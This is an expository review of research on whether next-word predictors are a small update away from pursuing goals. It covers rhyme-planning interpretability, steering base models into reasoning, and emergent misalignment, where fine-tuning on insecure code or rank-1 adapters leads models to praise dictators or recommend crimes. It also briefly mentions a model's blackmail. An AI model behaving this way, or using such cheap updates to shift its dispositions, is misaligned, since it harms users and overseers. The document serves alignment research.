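Their agents take a goal as an input, and a goal can consist of several subgoals in order. A world model is a list of probabilities *P* for each action in each state, giving the chance that it leads to each possible next state. The theorem shows that anyone can recover an estimate *P̂* of these probabilities just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does. The error is at most

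√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))),

where *n* is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in a row, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best.

In this method, an experimenter offers an agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an action sometimes opens a door. The goals could be to make the door open at most 20 times in 50 attempts, or more than 20 times. An agent that has learned that the door opens 60% of the time should choose the higher range. If the experimenter keeps raising the threshold above 20, the point at which the agent switches to the lower range shows roughly how often the door opens.

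For *P* = 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to about 0.14. The team also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still fairly accurate and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

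Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. Such an agent can behave perfectly by picking the best action in each state, which doesn't require knowing how likely that action is to succeed.

The theorem gives some support to the argument about one small update, because it means that general agents and good predictors of the world have a lot in common. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out good actions for any well-defined goal. A predictor with such a model doesn't need to relearn the world to become an agent.

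But the theorem doesn't imply that a system with a model is an agent. A tide table, for example, contains excellent predictions but doesn't pursue any outcome. The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, and the team says explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan. It also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its environment, whereas the trader's predictor went wrong because it couldn't see what the trader saw.

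### Four meanings of "small"

Whether a predictor is a small update away from pursuing outcomes depends on what "small" means. It could mean that the update takes little information to describe, changes few weights, needs little training data, or is one that ordinary training already pushes toward. People who find the argument alarming often mean the last of these, but the evidence they give is usually about the others.

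We can measure information by how improbable the new behaviour is under the old predictor. In the example with two actions, always taking the better action requires log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, because the predictor gives that action a probability of 0.1. A plan of 20 such choices in a row takes about 66 bits, so someone who knew the plan could describe it to the network in roughly eight typed characters.

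If the plan has to be found from data and only the complete plan succeeds, the predictor would need about 10²⁰ attempts on average to produce one success to retrain it on. Giving credit for partial progress would greatly reduce that number, but someone would have to know what counts as progress.

An edit that changes few weights can still require a lot of information or data. For the smallest Craftax grafts, specifying which 500 weights to replace takes over 7,000 bits, and finding them took a lot of training. By contrast, changing one number in a Decision Transformer's input can change its target without altering any weights.

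A change can be small by all these measures and still be one that training works against. For example, a predictor might have a single weight, *g*, that controls where its planner gets its goal. When *g* is 0, the planner uses the goal the network has inferred for the person it is predicting. When *g* is 1, it uses one fixed goal, A. For values in between, the network mixes the two predictions in proportion. Changing *g* from 0 to 1 alters one weight, takes almost no information to describe, and needs no data if made by hand.

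Suppose half the people in the data want A and go left, while the other half want B and go right. The network can tell who wants what, and everyone takes the wrong turn 10% of the time. With *g* at 0, the average loss is 0.47 bits. With *g* at 1, the network predicts the people who want A just as well, but its loss for the others rises to about 3 bits, so the average is 1.74 bits. Any increase in *g* from 0 raises the loss, so training for prediction pushes *g* back toward 0.

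Cohen and Hutter reply to the suggestion that a network might confuse two explanations that are only a small edit apart. Training selects networks by how well they fit the data, not by how well slightly edited versions of them would. If a small edit would improve the fit, training will probably make it. For the predictor with the single weight, this makes outcome pursuit less likely, because a network that had drifted to the fixed goal would need only one small update to predict properly again.

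| Change | Information | Weights changed | Training data | Does training push that way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a Decision Transformer for a higher score | One number | None | None | No, a user sets the input |
| Give the Craftax agent a new reward | Thousands of bits | 500 to 50,000 | 50 million steps | Only with the new reward |
| Retrain on successes for four rounds | About 3 bits | Possibly many | Four batches of the predictor's own successes | Yes, if someone discards the failures |
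| Set *g* to 1 | Almost none | One | None | No, training for prediction pushes back |

The result for *g* depends on the variety of goals in the data. If only one person in a thousand wanted B, fixing the goal at A would raise the average loss by about 0.0025 bits, and training would push *g* back towards 0 much more weakly. If everyone wanted A, the loss would be the same for every value of *g*, and training wouldn't favour inferring the goal over fixing it. The maze mouse was in a similar position, because its cheese was always in the corner. A predictor trained only on chess players who were trying to win might therefore have a planner that can't plan for anything else. It would still predict their mistakes, and training for prediction would still penalise it for playing better than they do.

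## How small are the changes that redirect language models?

Large language models are first trained to predict text, and researchers have edited them more than any other kind of model. Some very small edits greatly change what they write. The edits affect different things, such as the word that ends a line of verse or the sort of character the model sounds like, but few of them clearly involve a search.

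### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined whether their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing poetry, picks a rhyme first and writes towards it, or writes freely and looks for a rhyme at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The team had trained a second network to break Claude's activations into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the team suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the middle of the line as well as the end, so Claude seems to have been writing towards a word it had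 already chosen.

The team also injected a new word into 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) points out two limits that the team acknowledged. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. They also didn't say how strong their edits were.

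This edit redirected a plan, but it's less clear that it redirected a search. Having "rabbit" and "habit" active together suggests that Claude was considering alternatives, but the experiment doesn't show how it chose between them. One of the injected words was "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". If Claude had still been comparing words by rhyme, "green" should have been rejected. The edit probably took effect after any such comparison, so it changed the chosen word but not the standard for choosing it.

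### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, using ordinary steering vectors, each made from 85 lines with one rhyme and 85 lines with another. They added 1.5 times the vector at a single point, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models, when steered, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and appears even in models with only a billion weights.

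That conclusion depends on what counts as planning. Editing the last word of the first line may just change the model's information about which sound it has to match. The edit would work equally well on a model that writes the second line freely and looks back for a rhyme only near the end. The maze mouse raises the same problem, since that edit may have changed a belief about the cheese.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate the two by comparing edits at the last word with edits at the line break. Each edit replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the line break's activations at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Edits at the last word worked well in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, so the rhyme information seems to move from the last word to the line break at about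 that depth.

The same edit at the line break did almost nothing in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. These models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Yet linear probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in all three models. From the probes alone, all three would have seemed to use a plan stored there, but only one did.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. The five heads are a very small part of the model, which has 27 billion weights. However, the experiment used only five pairs of rhymes, and the success rate of the full replacement ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs.

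Jacopin's results for smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, were almost entirely negative. Replacing all activations at the line break, in every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. In another test, Jacopin injected a rhyming word at the line break and let the model write the whole line. This edit had a strong effect, but only on the next word. The injected word began the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where planning occurs and doesn't think it refutes the result for Claude, a much larger model.

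### Writing towards a word

To plan a line, a model has to find the final word early and choose earlier words that lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied both steps in the Qwen3 family.

The first experiment tested a very short plan. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only because the word after that is "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model usually got this right, while the smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were already active in the larger model before it chose the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely, so the model does choose one word to suit a later one.

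The evidence for rhymes was weaker. Steering made the larger models produce a new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the steered lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the originals did. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each line and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about as often from the steered lines as from the originals.

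Maar and colleagues got a more positive result from a different test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the rest of the line must have prepared for that rhyme to some extent. Both results could be right if models write towards their rhymes only a little.

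Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for different tasks, according to how much each task matters for reducing the training loss. This counts against the idea that training on prediction produces one general search that can be given any goal. They also suggest that predictors may be slow to learn to plan because the model always receives the correct next word during training, even if its own prediction was wrong. Unlike a model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs, it doesn't have to continue from its own wrong predictions.

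### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Fine-tuning can produce much broader changes than a new rhyme. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team trained a model on the same code but presented it as material for a security course. Because the code had the same flaws, the apparent intention behind them must have made the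 difference.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (this is not the Turner who supervised the maze project) got a similar effect with a much smaller update. They used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds a simple correction to them. The smallest kind has rank 1, and its correction is the product of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *b* × *a*ᵀ

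Here *s* sets the strength of the correction. If *a* is (3, 1), *b* is (1, 2) and *s* is 1, the correction adds 3 and 1 to the first row of weights and 6 and 2 to the second. A square matrix with 5,120 rows has about 26 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it needs 2 × 5,120 = 10,240 numbers. The correction therefore contains little information, but it can still change all 26 million weights.

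A rank-1 adapter is closely related to a steering vector. When activations *h* reach the edited layer, the adapter adds a fixed vector *b* scaled by *s* × (*a*·*h*), so its strength depends on how well the activations match the pattern *a*. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength for every input.

This difference may help explain why the steering vectors that *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* extracted from small adapters reproduced only part of the adapters' effect. The post concludes that emergent misalignment has a direction but that no single layer or vector captures it.

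Such training also takes little compute. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used larger adapters, of rank 32, and each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU. By most measures of size, a very small update can change a language model's behaviour on many subjects.

Training on bad examples also favours general misbehaviour over misbehaviour on a single subject. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave on just one subject, but only with an extra penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution fitted the training data better and was less affected by disturbances. Experts surveyed earlier had not predicted that narrow training would generalize so widely.

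A commenter on the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* suggested that giving bad advice only about medicine is harder for a model than giving bad advice about everything, because the model has to connect its behaviour to the subject of the question instead of making one change that applies to every question.

### A new character or a new goal?

A language model learns to predict text by many authors, so it has to infer what sort of person is writing. One explanation of emergent misalignment, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that the model infers from insecure code that the code's author is malicious, then answers other questions as a malicious person would.

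A few examples can be enough to shift a model toward assuming a malicious author. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against a malicious author, and such an author is twice as likely as a benign one to write each insecure example. Ten examples change the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. After 6,000 examples, there should be no doubt left. But Betley's model still gave acceptable answers most of the time, so if this account is right, the inference must only partly affect answers to questions that don't look like code.

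The rival explanation, the accumulation account, is that learning to write insecure code changes whatever weights help with that task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour too. This explanation involves no inference about the author.

Nadaf looked for the malicious character in a 14-billion-weight model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing them as careful. Since the answers were identical, the differences in activations should reflect how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

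Blocking the shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Random directions had neither effect. This is good evidence that the model already contained something like a reckless character and that training could use it.

However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented the fine-tuning from working at all. Nadaf also didn't reproduce Betley's comparison between insecure and educational code. The inference account predicts more misalignment from insecure code, but in Nadaf's experiments, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for educational code.

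Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that steering a single feature could misalign up to 62% of a model's answers, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with such features, they found many stories about villains and domination, which gives some idea of where the misaligned character comes from.

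The evidence mostly suggests that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. This resembles the second of the four changes that an edit might make to a maze agent, changing which of its existing goals it pursues. A villain can have goals, but the experimenter has to choose from the characters in the model's training text, so this method couldn't give a model a goal that none of those characters has.

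The experiments don't show that the model pursues outcomes either. They score single answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. As with Gemini's blackmail, a single answer could come from either a predictor playing the role of a dictator or a system whose goal is to become one. Researchers could learn more by giving the model a long task and checking whether it keeps working towards the same result after its first plan fails.

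### One character or a muddle?

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on a particular character changed its behaviour consistently across many subjects while preserving its general capabilities. This makes the change more relevant to retargeting than if the model gave harmful advice because training had damaged its knowledge.

However, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the idea of selecting a character doesn't predict how coherent that character will be, or whether it will explain everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. A model damaged this way might sound like a villain in some answers without having adopted a villain's character.

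*Persona-Model Collapse* proposes a good test. Researchers could fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in the voices of many other characters as it did before. If its usual assistant character still became harmful, that change wouldn't depend on a general collapse in the model's ability to play characters.

A smaller update to a model can have a broader effect than a larger one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after it was trained on insecure code through a rank-32 adapter, compared with 0.3% when all of its weights were trained on the same data.

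Their explanation is that switching character is a shortcut. An adapter has limited capacity to learn the details of insecure code, so it uses an existing character that already writes bad code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the task directly. This supports part of the worry about small updates, since it suggests that an update too small to build something new will tend to reuse what the model already has.

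But the malicious character isn't the only cause of misalignment. To test whether it was responsible, Drake and Eberstadt steered the same model away from it while fully fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a 7-billion-weight model from about 24% to 50%. Nadaf had eliminated misalignment by blocking similar directions, so the same kind of intervention can have opposite effects in different models and training methods.

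### Steering a base model into step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models are base models trained further to write out long chains of steps before they answer, and they solve hard mathematics problems much better than the base models do. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra training teaches models new skills or only when to use the skills they already have.

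1. They collected 430,122 sentences of written reasoning and grouped them automatically by the activations behind them. The groups corresponded to kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else.
2. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that made the base model continue a text as the reasoning model had.
3. They then let the base model solve new problems while the reasoning model read along. The reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step should come next, and the team added the corresponding vector to the base model's activations.

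The original October 2025 version reports these results for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Base model and reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Share of gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B and distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 9.8% |
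| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a distilled model learned by imitating a stronger model's outputs. The widely quoted 91% comes from the best pair, which recovered only 58% of the gap on easier problems, where the base model already scored 92.6%.

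Much of the gain came from a general push towards the reasoning model's way of writing. The team trained one extra vector on general samples of that writing. With only this vector, the best base model scored 76.8%, which recovers 58% of the gap. Adding the other vectors at random times raised the score to 77.8%, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2%. So using the right vector at the right time added about seven percentage points, less than the general push did.

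The reasoning model determined the strength of the steering as well as its timing. At each steered token, Venhoff and colleagues tried several strengths and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. These repeated choices add information beyond the 15 vectors, which, as the team argues, can't contain the answers to hundreds of different problems. If the reasoning model chose among eight options at 120 points in a solution, it could contribute up to 3 × 120 = 360 bits. That could be enough to steer the base model away from several mistakes, though not enough to write out the solution.

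*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* also found that a few moments matter most. It compared a small base model with a stronger reasoning model, word by word, and found that about 8% of the words accounted for most of the difference between the two models. These words tended to come early, when the model was deciding how to approach the problem.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* gives a reason to doubt that base models already have the full ability to reason. It found a direction present in the activations of both a base model and its reasoning version. Steering along this direction made the reasoning model backtrack (go back on an earlier step), but not the base model. The base model apparently represents something relevant to backtracking but hasn't learned to use it.

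When a model tries an approach, rejects it and tries another, the text it writes can amount to a search. Steering vectors can therefore make a base model search more than it otherwise would. The target still comes from the problem in the prompt, and the vectors don't change it. These experiments support the idea that training on prediction leaves a network with useful mechanisms it doesn't normally use, but they don't show that anyone can redirect those mechanisms from inside the network.

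### Imitating foresight

A small change can only switch on an ability that the model already has. In June 2026, researchers working on language-model agents reported a case where the ability seemed to be missing. They wanted agents to write out a plan's probable outcome and estimate the plan's chance of success before acting.

After fine-tuning on examples of such forecasts, the agents wrote text that looked like a prediction but didn't reliably anticipate what would happen. The researchers called this a gap between format and capability. To close it, they first trained the agents to predict the results of actions, then taught them to write the forecasts, and finally used reinforcement learning to make the forecasts accurate and useful. This worked better than the other training methods they tried, on both search tasks and mathematics.

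The result is consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' findings, because looking ahead in an agent's environment and checking a step in a proof are different skills. The internet contains many worked solutions to mathematics problems, but probably far fewer records of what happens after an agent clicks a particular link. If so, how small an update can be depends on which skills the predictor's earlier training encouraged.

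An agent's written plans are therefore also weak evidence of planning. After very little training, an agent can list several options, predict their results and announce a choice, even if the predictions have no connection to what would happen.

### How reliable is steering?

Most of these experiments needed considerable tuning to find an edit that worked. Hanna and Ameisen tried different multipliers before settling on −3 for the old rhyme's features and 7 for the new one's. Jacopin found that the best strength varied from 1 to 25 across seven combinations of models and feature sets. In one of these, injecting a different feature raised the probability of the new word 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

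Even that increase left the probability below 1%, because it had started at less than one in a million. Only two of the seven combinations reached probabilities high enough to change what the model would normally write. Reporting only the relative increase from steering can therefore make a useless edit look powerful.

Jacopin also checked random features, which had their strongest effects at the same place in the text as the chosen ones, just before the model produced its next word. The chosen features were much stronger in the two successful combinations. But the location of the effect showed little about where the model planned, because an edit just before the output is bound to have a large influence, as with the Sokoban channels that hold only the next action.

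Small differences in training data can similarly mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model alternately on good and bad financial advice, using a rank-1 adapter in some runs and a larger one in others. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign the model, and later training on bad advice had little effect, which suggested that the model had become resistant to it.

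Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that misalignment and its reversal both depend heavily on superficial features of the data. They also found no consistent link between the model's behaviour and the sudden change of direction that Edward Turner's team had seen in the adapter during training.

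Removing a disposition may be harder than producing one. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the malicious character out of a fine-tuned model's weights, but none worked. After the most precise edit, the same amount of steering still brought the character back, and the model had rebuilt about 97% of the relevant activity in the directions Nadaf had cleared.
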